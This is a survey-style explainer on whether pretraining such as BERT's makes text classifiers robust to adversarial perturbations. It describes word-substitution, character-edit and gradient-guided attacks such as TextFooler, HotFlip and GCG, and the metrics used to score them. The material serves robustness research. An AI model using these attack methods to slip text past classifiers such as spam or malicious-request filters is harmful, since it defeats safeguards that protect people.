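# Do pretrained contextual embeddings such as BERT make text models more robust to adversarial perturbations?

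## Contextual embeddings, text attacks and how accuracy under attack is measured

A text model is a program that reads text and returns a decision, such as whether a film review is favourable, which topic a news story belongs to, or which database query answers a typed question. Most are neural networks. Until about 2018, the usual method was to train a new network on labelled examples of a single task. The method that replaced it is to take a pretrained encoder, a network that has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text, and train it a little further on the task. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, is the best-known pretrained encoder.

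Models built on pretrained encoders make fewer errors on ordinary text, but some text is written to cause errors. Spammers, for example, reword messages to get them past filters. Researchers imitate them by making small changes to test inputs, called adversarial perturbations, and call a model robust to the extent that its correct answers stay correct after these changes. Some researchers have guessed that starting from a pretrained encoder makes a text model more robust. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), a paper mainly about image models, repeats a conjecture from earlier work on language that the amount of text used to pretrain BERT, about three billion tokens, and the way BERT learns from it may both aid robustness. Testing this guess requires defining "pretrained", "attack" and "more robust", since researchers have used all three terms in more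 than one way.

### Static and contextual embeddings

A neural network that processes text first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. The simplest method is a lookup table, which Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing*, write as a matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry. A word gets the same column wherever it occurs, so these embeddings are called static. GloVe, a widely used set of static embeddings, is built from counts of which words appear together in a large corpus.

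The word "play" shows what a static embedding leaves out. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, looked up its nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors and found "playing", "game", "players", "football" and the like, nearly all from sport. They then ran whole sentences through a pretrained network and took the vector it computed for "play" in each. For a sentence about a baseball fielder's spectacular play, the nearest match was a sentence praising another player's all-round play. For a sentence about an actress signing up for a Broadway play, it was one about actors with good parts in a successful play. These vectors are contextual embeddings. In the notation of Qiu and colleagues, an encoder $f_{enc}$ reads the whole text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and returns one vector per position:

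$$[h_1, h_2, \dots, h_T] = f_{enc}(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T)$$

Every output depends on every input, which could help or hurt robustness. When an attacker replaces one word, the surrounding words can move the vector at that position back towards a meaning that fits the sentence. But the replacement also shifts the vectors of words the attacker didn't change, which cannot happen with a lookup table. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger, so experiments are needed to find out.

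GloVe vectors are also pretrained on unlabelled text; Qiu and colleagues count them as the first generation of pretrained models and contextual encoders as the second. In a model built on GloVe, however, only the table of word vectors is pretrained, and the layers above it are trained from scratch. Those layers usually take account of context too. A common choice is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read, so its internal vector for "play" also depends on the neighbouring words. But it learns to use context from the labelled examples of one task, sometimes only a few thousand, whereas BERT learned from billions of words.

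### ELMo and BERT

The pretrained network of Peters and colleagues is ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models). It contains a two-layer LSTM that learned to predict the next word in about 30 million sentences, and a second one that learned to predict the previous word. It builds its input from characters, so it can produce a vector for any string, including words it never met in training. Someone who wants to use ELMo freezes its weights, runs the task's text through it, and gives the task-specific model a weighted sum of its layers for each word:

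$$ELMo_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j \, h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the vector that layer $j$ computes for word $k$. The task-specific model learns the weights $s_j$ and the scale $\gamma$, and takes the result as input alongside its usual static embedding. Using a pretrained encoder this way is called frozen features.

BERT has a different architecture, the Transformer, in which each position can draw directly on every other position in the text. For its main pretraining task, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the positions in each text at random and trained the network to predict the original word at each. If "hairy" is selected in "my dog is hairy", a blank marker replaces it 80% of the time, a random word replaces it 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and it stays unchanged the other 10%. Nothing in the input marks which words are genuine, so the encoder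 has to maintain a context-based prediction for every word. BERT is thus trained on slightly corrupted text throughout pretraining, with about 1.5% of tokens swapped at random. This may not harden it against attackers, because they pick the most damaging swaps, which a random draw seldom produces. A second task was to predict whether one passage really follows another. The training text contained 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from Wikipedia, and the two published sizes have 110 million and 340 million weights.

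BERT's subword tokenisation splits every word into pieces from a fixed list of 30,000, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". This lets BERT handle rare words, but a typing error can break a familiar word into pieces that rarely appeared together in its training data.

Devlin and colleagues mostly fine-tuned BERT, adding a small output layer and training both the new and the existing weights on the task's labelled data. They also compared fine-tuning with frozen features on a task of finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. The task was scored by F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of reported names that are correct. Fine-tuning the smaller BERT gave 96.4. Freezing it and feeding its top four layers to a new LSTM gave 96.1, while feeding the LSTM only BERT's context-free input embeddings gave 91.0. On unaltered text, the contextual layers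 therefore added about five points, and fine-tuning them added only 0.3 more. These results may not hold for altered text, because attackers probe behaviour that an ordinary test set doesn't cover.

### What counts as an adversarial text example

In image recognition an attacker can alter pixels so slightly that nobody sees the change. Text has no such invisible change, because a reader can always spot a different word. Definitions for text therefore ask for similarity. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, take a model $F$ that maps a text $X$ to a label and call $X_{adv}$ a valid adversarial example if

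$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad Sim(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

A successful attack changes the prediction while keeping the similarity between the original and altered texts at or above a threshold $\epsilon$. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) uses an equivalent form that limits the distance between the texts. Attackers usually measure similarity by passing both texts through a second network, which turns each into a single vector, and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sets the threshold at 0.84.

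Li and colleagues also changed the first condition. They require that the prediction differ from the true label $y$, whereas Jin and colleagues require that it differ from the earlier prediction. Read literally, Li and colleagues' condition makes any text that the model already gets wrong an adversarial example of itself, with no alteration. Jin and colleagues' condition, also read literally, counts an alteration that corrects a mistake as a successful attack. Researchers avoid both problems by attacking only inputs that the model first classifies correctly, for which the two definitions are equivalent. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) states this rule explicitly.

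The threshold is a stand-in for meaning preservation, which requires that people give the altered text the same meaning and label as the original. Researchers dispute how often attacks preserve meaning, but some clearly do. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) changed "film" to "films" in the review sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". This reversed the sentiment predicted by a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews.

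Attackers alter text in four main ways. The question "what state is the largest in population", from a geography database, can illustrate them. Its rewordings for the first and last ways come from *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021).

- Word substitution replaces single words with near-synonyms: "what state is the most in population".
- Character edits misspell words in ways a reader easily repairs: "what state is the largest in popluation".
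- Added text leaves the original intact and places distracting material beside it that does not change the right answer.
- Paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence: "state with the largest population".

The definition is stricter for the semantic parsers that Huang and colleagues study, which turn a question into a formal query. Even a slight change in the question's meaning may make a different query correct, so a parser's response counts as an error only if human judges agree that the edit left the meaning exactly the same.

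An attack on a particular model is a search, whatever kind of alteration it makes. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library for running attacks, divides each one into four parts: a goal, such as any wrong label; constraints that a candidate text must satisfy; a transformation that proposes candidates; and a search method that decides which to try. Each part has settings, so the name of an attack doesn't fully specify it. Li and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy fell as they gave the attacker more synonyms for each word, with little further change beyond 50. They then fixed the number at 50 and let the attacker change at most 30% of the words in short news items and 10% in long film reviews. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) notes that the same model has a higher accuracy when the attacker is allowed fewer queries to it.

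Such limits can affect comparisons between models. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) counted successful attacks by the number of words changed. With one to three changes, an LSTM was the most vulnerable, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same family. Among attacks that took four or more changes, the order reversed, presumably because the more robust models took more changes to fool. An experiment that allows at most three changes will therefore show a larger advantage for the pretrained models than one that allows more.

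### Gradients, queries and reused attacks

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. In the "white-box" setting, they have full access and can compute gradients, which measure how steeply the model's error rises as each part of the input changes. HotFlip, an early method that *destroR* (2025) summarises, uses the gradient to pick the character or word whose replacement should raise the error most. In the "black-box" setting, attackers can only submit texts and read the model's outputs. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) subdivides this setting by whether the output includes probabilities or only a label. Probabilities help a great deal because the attacker can see when a change has lowered the model's confidence, even if the label hasn't changed. TextFooler, the word-substitution attack of Jin and colleagues, relies on these probabilities.

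Access to a model's gradients gives an attacker an advantage. *WADBERT* (2026) tested a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests against four query-only attacks and one that used gradients to choose which words to change. The gradient-guided attack had the highest success rate on both datasets. When a model withstands a query-only attack, the result is therefore best read as an upper limit on its robustness, because a better-informed attacker might have found errors that this one missed.

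An experimenter must also choose which model the attack searches against. An adaptive attack queries the model under test, while a transferred attack reuses texts made against another model or written without querying any model. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) calls these settings targeted and static. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* that the two can give very different results. They fine-tuned BERT to label film-review sentences as positive or negative, attacked it with TextFooler, and kept the altered texts. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 5.7%. They then fine-tuned BERT again, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The new model scored 45.4% on the texts from the first attack, but 3.5% when they ran TextFooler against it directly. For longer film reviews, the corresponding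 figures were 76.6% and 1.6%.

Changing the seed does not make a model robust, so the 40 or 75 points that the new model seemed to gain reflect how closely the altered texts were fitted to the first model. This matters for comparisons between BERT and older models, because researchers often altered texts to fool one and then tested the other on them. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), for example, attacked LSTM and convolutional classifiers and then tested BERT on the resulting texts. If BERT does better on such texts, part of its lead may arise because the texts were made to fool a different model.

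Transferred attacks are still useful because they can test all models on one fixed set of texts, which people need to check for meaning only once. Huang and colleagues did this by asking three crowd workers about each reworded question. Alterations written in advance, such as the surface-level ones in *Evasion Attacks* (2026), also favour no particular model. They measure how well a model handles variation that might occur without an attack, but give little indication of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

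### Four measures, and how they can disagree

Suppose we attack a model on $N$ test inputs. The attack skips the $n_{skip}$ inputs that the model already gets wrong. Of the rest, it causes errors on $n_{succ}$ and fails on $n_{fail}$. These counts define four measures.

- Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered inputs: $C = (N - n_{skip})/N$.
- Accuracy under attack is the accuracy once the attack has done its work: $A = n_{fail}/N$.
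- Relative drop is the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes: $(C - A)/C$.
- Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors: $n_{succ}/(N - n_{skip})$.

The formulas for accuracy under attack and attack success rate come from *SemRoDe* (2024). Substituting the counts into the relative drop gives $n_{succ}/(N - n_{skip})$, which is the attack success rate, so the two measures are equal for an adaptive attack that skips existing errors. Li and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1% on a set of news stories. That is a relative drop of 79.8%, which nearly matches their reported success rate of 79.6%. The small gap could arise if they measured clean accuracy on a slightly different set of inputs from the ones they attacked.

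With transferred attacks, the relative drop in accuracy can differ from the attack success rate, because examples the model originally got wrong are also altered, and an alteration may turn a wrong answer into a right one. TRANX, one of the parsers that Huang and colleagues tested, correctly answered 82.2% of a set of questions about job listings in their original form and 86.1% after random swaps of small words such as "in" and "among". Its relative drop was therefore negative, which is impossible for a success rate. For this reason, Huang and colleagues report accuracy both on all the altered questions and on those whose originals the parser had answered correctly.

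The measures can rank two models differently. In an invented example, models A and B are each tested on 1,000 inputs. A classifies 900 correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 540 of those. B classifies 700 correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 350 of those.

| Measure (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | 36% | 35% |
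| Drop in percentage points | 54 | 35 |
| Relative drop, equal here to attack success rate | 60% | 50% |

A's accuracy under attack is one point higher than B's, but A also loses more accuracy than B, both in points and as a proportion of its original accuracy. Which model is "more robust" therefore depends on whether robustness means accuracy under attack or the loss in accuracy.

Each measure suits a different purpose. Accuracy under attack is useful to an operator who expects every input to be hostile and wants to know how often the system will still be right. If only a fraction $p$ of inputs are hostile, and attackers pick them without regard to how hard they are, the expected accuracy is $(1-p)C + pA$. With one input in ten under attack, model A would score 84.6% and model B 66.5%, so the operator would choose model A. The attack success rate is useful to an attacker who wants to know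 the chance of overturning a correct decision. It is also useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method has made correct decisions harder to overturn, apart from making more of them. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts success only on correctly classified inputs to keep clean accuracy from confounding the result. The drop in points shows the operator how much accuracy an attack removes, but it can make weak models look more robust than they are because they have fewer points to lose.

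No measure is reliable on its own. A broken classifier that labels every review positive scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and no attack can change that. Its relative drop is zero and its accuracy under attack is higher than that of both A and B, but its clean accuracy shows that it does no better than chance.

Papers also define these terms differently. *TextDecepter* (2020) calls the drop in percentage points the "attack success rate", which for A would be 54 instead of 60. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the attack success rate. If the attack skips texts the model already misclassifies, that gives 40 for A and 50 for B, which reverses the ranking by accuracy in the table. It is safest to find the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack and calculate the other measures from them. Recent papers usually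 report both. For example, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports that BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.1% to 10.3% under TextFooler, a relative drop of 89%.

### The claim and the comparison it needs

The claim that pretraining makes text models more robust has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker is that a model built on a pretrained encoder has higher accuracy under attack than one without, when both learn the same task from the same labelled data and face the same attack. The stronger adds that the pretrained model also has a smaller relative drop in accuracy. These need to be judged separately because pretraining raises clean accuracy. When Peters and colleagues added ELMo to an existing model that sorts film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, its accuracy on unaltered text rose from 51.4% to 54.7%.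 If an attack then removed the same share of correct answers with and without ELMo, the model with ELMo would still have higher accuracy under attack, which would support only the weaker claim.

"The same attack" has to mean the same procedure, with identical constraints and budget, run afresh against each model. The altered texts will then differ between models because the attack adapts to each one. "With and without pretraining" should mean that nothing else changes, so the ideal comparison for BERT is a network of identical design that starts from random weights. The usual comparison model differs in other ways too. Jin and colleagues, for example, compare a 12-layer BERT with 110 million weights to a one-layer LSTM that uses GloVe vectors, and the two differ in architecture, size and tokenisation as well as pretraining.

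## Separating pretraining from architecture, size and clean accuracy

BERT differs from the usual LSTM in many ways besides pretraining, so a better result for BERT under attack does not show that pretraining is the cause. An experimenter must hold the other factors fixed, or at least estimate how much each one matters.

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) estimated how much different model properties affect the success of transferred attacks. They trained 63 classifiers that varied in architecture, in the units of text they read, in their word vectors and in depth. They then swapped words for synonyms until one classifier failed, and tested the altered texts on the others. The attacks worked best against a copy of the same model trained from a different random start. On news stories, the success rate was about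 29 points below that baseline when the two models read text in different units, such as words and characters. A different architecture lowered it by 20 points, different word vectors by 9, and a different depth by 7.

Tokenisation may therefore account for much of BERT's apparent robustness to transferred attacks. The table shows the share of altered news stories that fooled each kind of model. The BERT family includes BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact version of BERT.

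| Altered texts made against | Word-level models, random vectors | Word-level models, GloVe | Character-level models | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level models, random vectors | 45.7% | 38.9% | 21.4% | 16.6% |
| BERT family | 34.8% | 32.9% | 32.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial texts generated against word-level models fooled the BERT family 29 points less often than they fooled other word-level models. But character-level models, which had no pretraining, were almost as hard to fool. When the texts were generated against the BERT family itself, its advantage disappeared. Yuan and colleagues conclude that pretraining protects against transferred attacks even when only the word vectors are pretrained. Their evidence for this is weak for static embeddings. GloVe lowered the attack success rate by 7 points in the top row, but word2vec and fastText, which are also static, lowered it by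 only 1 and 2.

### A BERT without pretraining

Adaptive attacks have no separate source model to complicate the comparison. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, ran several on three models that label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The models were an LSTM, a pretrained and fine-tuned BERT, and a smaller BERT trained from random weights on only the labelled reviews. Clean accuracy was 90.7% for the LSTM, 93.7% for the pretrained BERT and 87.3% for the unpretrained one. The attacks targeted 100 reviews that all three models classified correctly.

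Every attack changed a single word. The random attack replaced a word with any other word from the vocabulary. The synonym attack went through the review word by word and tried each synonym from a list. The attention attacks picked the word with the highest or lowest attention score, which determines how much the model draws on that word, and tried replacements from the vocabulary until the prediction changed. The greedy attack blanked out each word in turn to find the one that mattered most to the prediction, then tried replacements for that word in the same way. A variant of the greedy attack looked for the replacement that least changed the model's vector for the whole sentence.

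| Attack success rate | LSTM | BERT without pretraining | Pretrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Synonym list | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Lowest attention score | 16% | 32% | 11% |
| Highest attention score | 62% | 35% | 17% |
| Greedy | 79% | 53% | 52% |
| Greedy, with similarity limit | 78% | 53% | 50% |

The unpretrained BERT differs from the LSTM mainly in architecture, and the pretrained BERT adds pretraining (and depth, as discussed below). The synonym attack's success rate fell by 12 points from the LSTM to the unpretrained BERT, and by another 9 from there to the pretrained BERT. The corresponding drops were 27 and 18 points for the strongest attention attack, and 26 and 1 for the greedy attack, which was the strongest overall. Pretraining thus helped against the weaker attacks but hardly at all against the greedy one.

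The 18-point gain against the attention attack may also overstate what pretraining did. The attention and greedy attacks use the same replacement words but choose which word to replace differently. The greedy attack fooled the pretrained BERT on 52 of the 100 reviews, so damaging replacements existed, and the attention attack missed most of them. Pretraining may therefore only have made attention scores less useful for finding a review's most vulnerable words. Hsieh and colleagues took the scores from BERT's first layer. When they used the last layer instead, the success rate fell below 10%, but that rate also depends on how well the scores identify vulnerable words.

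The synonym result is easier to attribute to pretraining because this attack allows only synonyms as replacements. An encoder pretrained on billions of words may already treat synonyms alike, whereas a network trained only on reviews has to learn this from the synonyms in those reviews.

Hsieh and colleagues write that both versions of BERT were consistently harder to fool than the LSTM. Their figures show a large architectural advantage against most of these attacks, but not all. An attack that chose the word with the lowest attention score fooled the unpretrained BERT twice as often as the LSTM.

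### How far 100 reviews can settle the matter

With only 100 reviews, chance could produce some of these gaps. If the two groups of results were independent, the standard error of the difference between 6% and 15% would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{100} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{100}} \approx 0.043$$

or about 4 points. The 9-point gap is roughly twice that, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one. Because both models faced the same reviews, the true figure depends on how far their failures overlapped. It would be 2.9 points if every review that fooled the pretrained BERT also fooled the unpretrained one, and 4.5 if none did.

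For the greedy attack, the standard error is about 7 points, so a 95% interval around the observed 1-point benefit runs from roughly 13 points of harm to 15 points of benefit. The experiment does not show that pretraining helps against the greedy attack, but a moderate benefit is still possible. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which would widen the intervals.

Another problem is that some attacks are invalid because they change the review's sentiment. The greedy attack can insert any word, including one that reverses the meaning. In one case it turned a restaurant's "nice treat" into "never a nice treat", which a good classifier should label negative. The similarity limit was meant to prevent this, and Hsieh and colleagues paid crowd workers to check the results. The workers' answers matched the original label 68.8% of the time for reviews altered to fool BERT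 and 52.1% for those altered to fool the LSTM, where guessing would give 50%. If those shares apply to the successful attacks, valid attacks succeeded on about 34% of reviews for BERT and 41% for the LSTM. The 28-point gap between the two models would shrink to about 7. The workers did not rate reviews altered to fool the unpretrained BERT, so the same correction is not possible for that model.

The similarity limit also differs between models because the attack measures similarity with each model's own sentence vectors. The models are therefore not tested with an identical attack.

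Two further experiments support an effect of architecture but cannot isolate pretraining. On entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the greedy attack fooled an LSTM on 95% of inputs and a pretrained BERT on 75%. Synonym substitutions fooled them on 63% and 56%, a gap of about one standard error. This experiment left out the unpretrained BERT because it could not reach satisfactory accuracy on clean inputs. The other experiment, on English-to-German translation, compared an LSTM with a Transformer that had no BERT-style pretraining. An attack that tried to force a chosen word into the translation succeeded on 27.5% of sentences for the LSTM and 10.5% for the Transformer. A typing error in one word per sentence lowered BLEU, a score for similarity to a human translation, by 46% for the LSTM and 25% for the Transformer. The Transformer was a public model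 downloaded already trained, so the two models may also have learned from different data.

### Clean accuracy and robustness can move apart

Choosing reviews that every model gets right removes the most obvious effect of clean accuracy, but it may not remove the whole effect. A more accurate model could also be more confident on those reviews, so an attacker would have to lower its confidence further to change its prediction. However, the LSTM had higher clean accuracy than the unpretrained BERT and still failed far more often under the greedy attack, so clean accuracy cannot explain that difference.

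*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a similar separation between clean accuracy and robustness within a single encoder. It compares training BERT directly on one classification dataset with training it on another dataset first. In one pairing, the extra stage raised clean accuracy from 78.0% to 80.8%. It also made the model more vulnerable to A2T, a word-substitution attack whose success rate rose from 25.4% to 33.0%, but slightly less vulnerable to TextFooler, whose success rate fell from 66.7% to 64.1%.

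Robustness is hard to interpret when a model's clean accuracy is very low. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* excluded generative models such as Llama3-8B from its benchmark for this reason. In preliminary tests, they classified unaltered text less accurately than the much smaller encoders BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

### Whether size could explain the gap

Hsieh and colleagues gave their unpretrained BERT three layers because they had limited training data, while the smaller of the two published BERT models has twelve. The difference in robustness between their two BERTs therefore combines the effects of pretraining and depth. Judging how serious this problem is requires evidence on how model size affects robustness.

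Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest relevant experiment in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuning classifiers from two families of pretrained language models. The Pythia family is especially useful because the models tested share an architecture and a pretraining corpus of about 300 billion tokens, but range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens to append to the input.

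On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on an artificial task, deciding whether one word is longer than another. In the second family, Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam.

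*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also finds no steady trend with size. It tests three pretrained reward models (models that score how good a text is) with about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The 3-billion-weight model was generally the most robust, but attacks that inserted a sentence succeeded more often as size increased.

Larger models are thus not reliably more robust, but some of the 9-point difference against synonyms in the Yelp experiment could still come from the nine extra layers. The Yelp task is much closer to classifying film reviews, where size helped most, than to spam detection. But all the models in these scaling experiments were pretrained, and depth may help less in a network trained only on labelled reviews. Training a twelve-layer BERT from scratch on the same Yelp reviews would directly separate the effect of pretraining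 from that of depth.

### Why attention might contain a one-word change

Hsieh and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why BERT's architecture might resist small changes. It concerns self-attention, the operation by which each position in a Transformer draws on the others. For a text of $n$ words with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W^Q (W^K)^\top x_j$$

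where $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are matrices of learned weights. The layer turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and uses them to average the words' contributions:

$$z_i = \sum_{j} \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} \, W^V x_j$$

Suppose an attacker replaces the word at position $c$, which moves its vector from $x_c$ to $x_c + \Delta$, where the length of $\Delta$ is at most $\delta$. For every other position $i$, only one score changes, the one that links $i$ to $c$. It changes by $x_i^\top u$, where $u = W^Q (W^K)^\top \Delta$. The length of $u$ is at most $C\delta$, with $C = \lVert W^Q \rVert \, \lVert W^K \rVert$. The theorem assumes that the vectors $x_i$ are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and concludes that

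$$E\,|s'_{ic} - s_{ic}| \le \frac{C\delta}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(|s'_{ic} - s_{ic}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{C\delta}{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}$$

The bound holds because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to one, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. The average of $(x_i^\top u)^2$ is then $\lVert u \rVert^2 / d$, and the average size of $x_i^\top u$ is at most $\lVert u \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. The published proof wrongly treats the average coordinate as $1/\sqrt{d}$ when it is zero, but the bound is correct. The smaller BERT uses vectors with 768 dimensions, so the average change in a score is at most $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 3.6%, of the ceiling $C\delta$, and most positions would barely change how much they draw on the changed word.

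An LSTM has no such barrier. It computes each internal vector partly from the previous one, so a change at one position can affect every later position. These effects may fade along the way, so Hsieh and colleagues measured how large they are. When the greedy attack with the similarity limit changed one word, the LSTM's internal vectors moved by 83% of their length on average, and those of the pretrained BERT by 56%.

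Several features of real attacks lie outside the theorem:

- It covers one layer with one attention head, whereas BERT runs several heads in each layer. In BERT, Hsieh and colleagues saw the change reach only some positions after the first layer and then spread to the whole text through later ones.
- It limits the change in the scores, but the changed word also passes on a new vector, $W^V(x_c + \Delta)$. Any position that already draws heavily on this word receives the full effect.
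- A word swap need not be a small change. Two perpendicular unit vectors are about 1.4 apart, which is more than the length of either.
- The direction of $u$ is fixed before the other words are drawn at random. A real attacker sees the sentence first, tries many replacements and keeps the most harmful.

The theorem does not depend on pretraining, since its bound has the same form whether the matrices hold pretrained or random weights. It might help to explain why the unpretrained BERT resisted the greedy attack better than the LSTM, but not why the pretrained BERT did better against synonyms.

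### How embeddings are really spread

The theorem's central premise is that vectors point evenly in all directions, a property called isotropy. If they did, the cosine of the angle between the vectors of two random words would average zero. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, a pretrained Transformer that predicts the next word. The average was above zero in every layer after the input, and generally higher in later layers. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth and almost 1 in the last.

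Unevenness of this kind can undo the theorem's protection. If unit vectors have an average cosine of $a$, their mean $m$ has length $\sqrt{a}$, which is about 0.77 when $a = 0.6$. The change in a score is then $m^\top u$, which is the same at every position, plus a part that varies from word to word. A replacement for which $u$ points along $m$ can shift the scores at all positions together by up to 77% of the length of $u$. Under the theorem's assumption, the average shift is at most 3.6%. Attackers search for replacements that have this effect, though not every replacement does.

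The theorem applies to the first layer, which receives static embeddings. These are more evenly spread than the vectors in later layers, but Ethayarajh found that only ELMo's character-based input layer was even. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work that found trained static embeddings shared a dominant direction related to word frequency, and itself finds unevenness in six recent large language models.

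Pretraining seems to make the problem worse. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, passed random inputs through an untrained Transformer layer with BERT's starting weights, and the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs. They then examined copies of BERT saved at successive stages of pretraining. The vectors from which the model computes its attention scores drifted along shared directions, which made the scores larger and concentrated attention on fewer words. The architecture therefore produces some unevenness by itself. Pretraining moves the encoder further from the theorem's premise, so any benefit of pretraining must have another source.

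Researchers disagree about how to measure and interpret this unevenness. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that average cosine is a flawed measure and that uneven vectors need not lie in a narrow cone, although many papers had described them that way. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) cites evidence that contextual embeddings are evenly spread within local regions, and that nearly all of BERT's vectors have large values in the same two components. Neither paper shows that the premise holds, because it requires an even spread over the whole sphere. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that unevenness may help models to generalise. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) found that evenness rises through a language model's early layers, then falls sharply just as clusters useful for the task appear. Preventing this fall made the models perform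 worse.

### Identical networks with different starting weights

In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) come closest to isolating the effect of pretraining. They compared three networks with the same structure, one with BERT's weights, one with RoBERTa's and one with random weights. They used gradients to find small harmful changes to the input embeddings of sentences from two language tasks, then measured how far the vectors in the last layer moved. The vectors moved less in BERT than in the random network, and least in RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text and for more steps.

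Since architecture and size were equal, pretraining must account for the difference. Yi and colleagues suggest that the masked-word task is responsible, because it trains the encoder to produce useful vectors from damaged input. However, their measurement is only indirect evidence about accuracy under attack. They changed each component of an embedding by at most 0.001, and replacing a word would usually change its embedding far more. They also measured only changes in internal vectors and did not count wrong answers. A network whose vectors move little may still change its answer if the original vector lies close to the boundary between two labels.

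### AdvGLUE and newer encoders

Many recent comparisons of pretrained models use Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE), a fixed set of altered inputs for tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of English-language tests. According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), AdvGLUE combines attacks on characters, words and sentence structure and focuses on models such as BERT and DeBERTa, while its successor, AdvGLUE++, covers large language models. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a service for testing language model safety, uses 576 AdvGLUE inputs, some generated by automatic attacks and others written by people to mislead models.

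AdvGLUE tests every model on the same texts, so it works as a transferred attack, and a high score may only mean that a model differs from the ones attacked to create the benchmark. Scores can also reflect changes unrelated to pretraining. *IM-BERT* (2025) uses a technique for solving differential equations to change how BERT's layers compute their outputs, and reports an average AdvGLUE accuracy 5.4 points above its baseline. It also matches or exceeds the larger BERT on AdvGLUE. For AdvGLUE++, *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures robustness by the drop in accuracy in percentage points, which can make models with low accuracy on unperturbed text look more robust than they are.

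Newer encoders still resist some kinds of attack better than others. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, to recognise machine-written text, and included altered examples in the training data. The model withstood simple character edits almost perfectly, but after sentence-level paraphrasing it caught only about 51% of machine-written texts when set to flag no more than 1% of human-written ones.

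These experiments compare only pretrained models, so they cannot show what pretraining contributes. An unpretrained encoder would be hard to include in AdvGLUE because several of the benchmark's tasks involve entailment, and Hsieh and colleagues could not train their unpretrained BERT to an acceptable accuracy on that kind of task.

### Unfamiliar text and wrong training labels

Some of the best-known evidence that pretraining improves "robustness" comes from tests on unaltered text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied natural distribution shifts by training models on one kind of text and testing them on another, such as short reviews by film critics and long reviews by the public. When the task was to judge how similar two sentences are, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT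 trained for entailment on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

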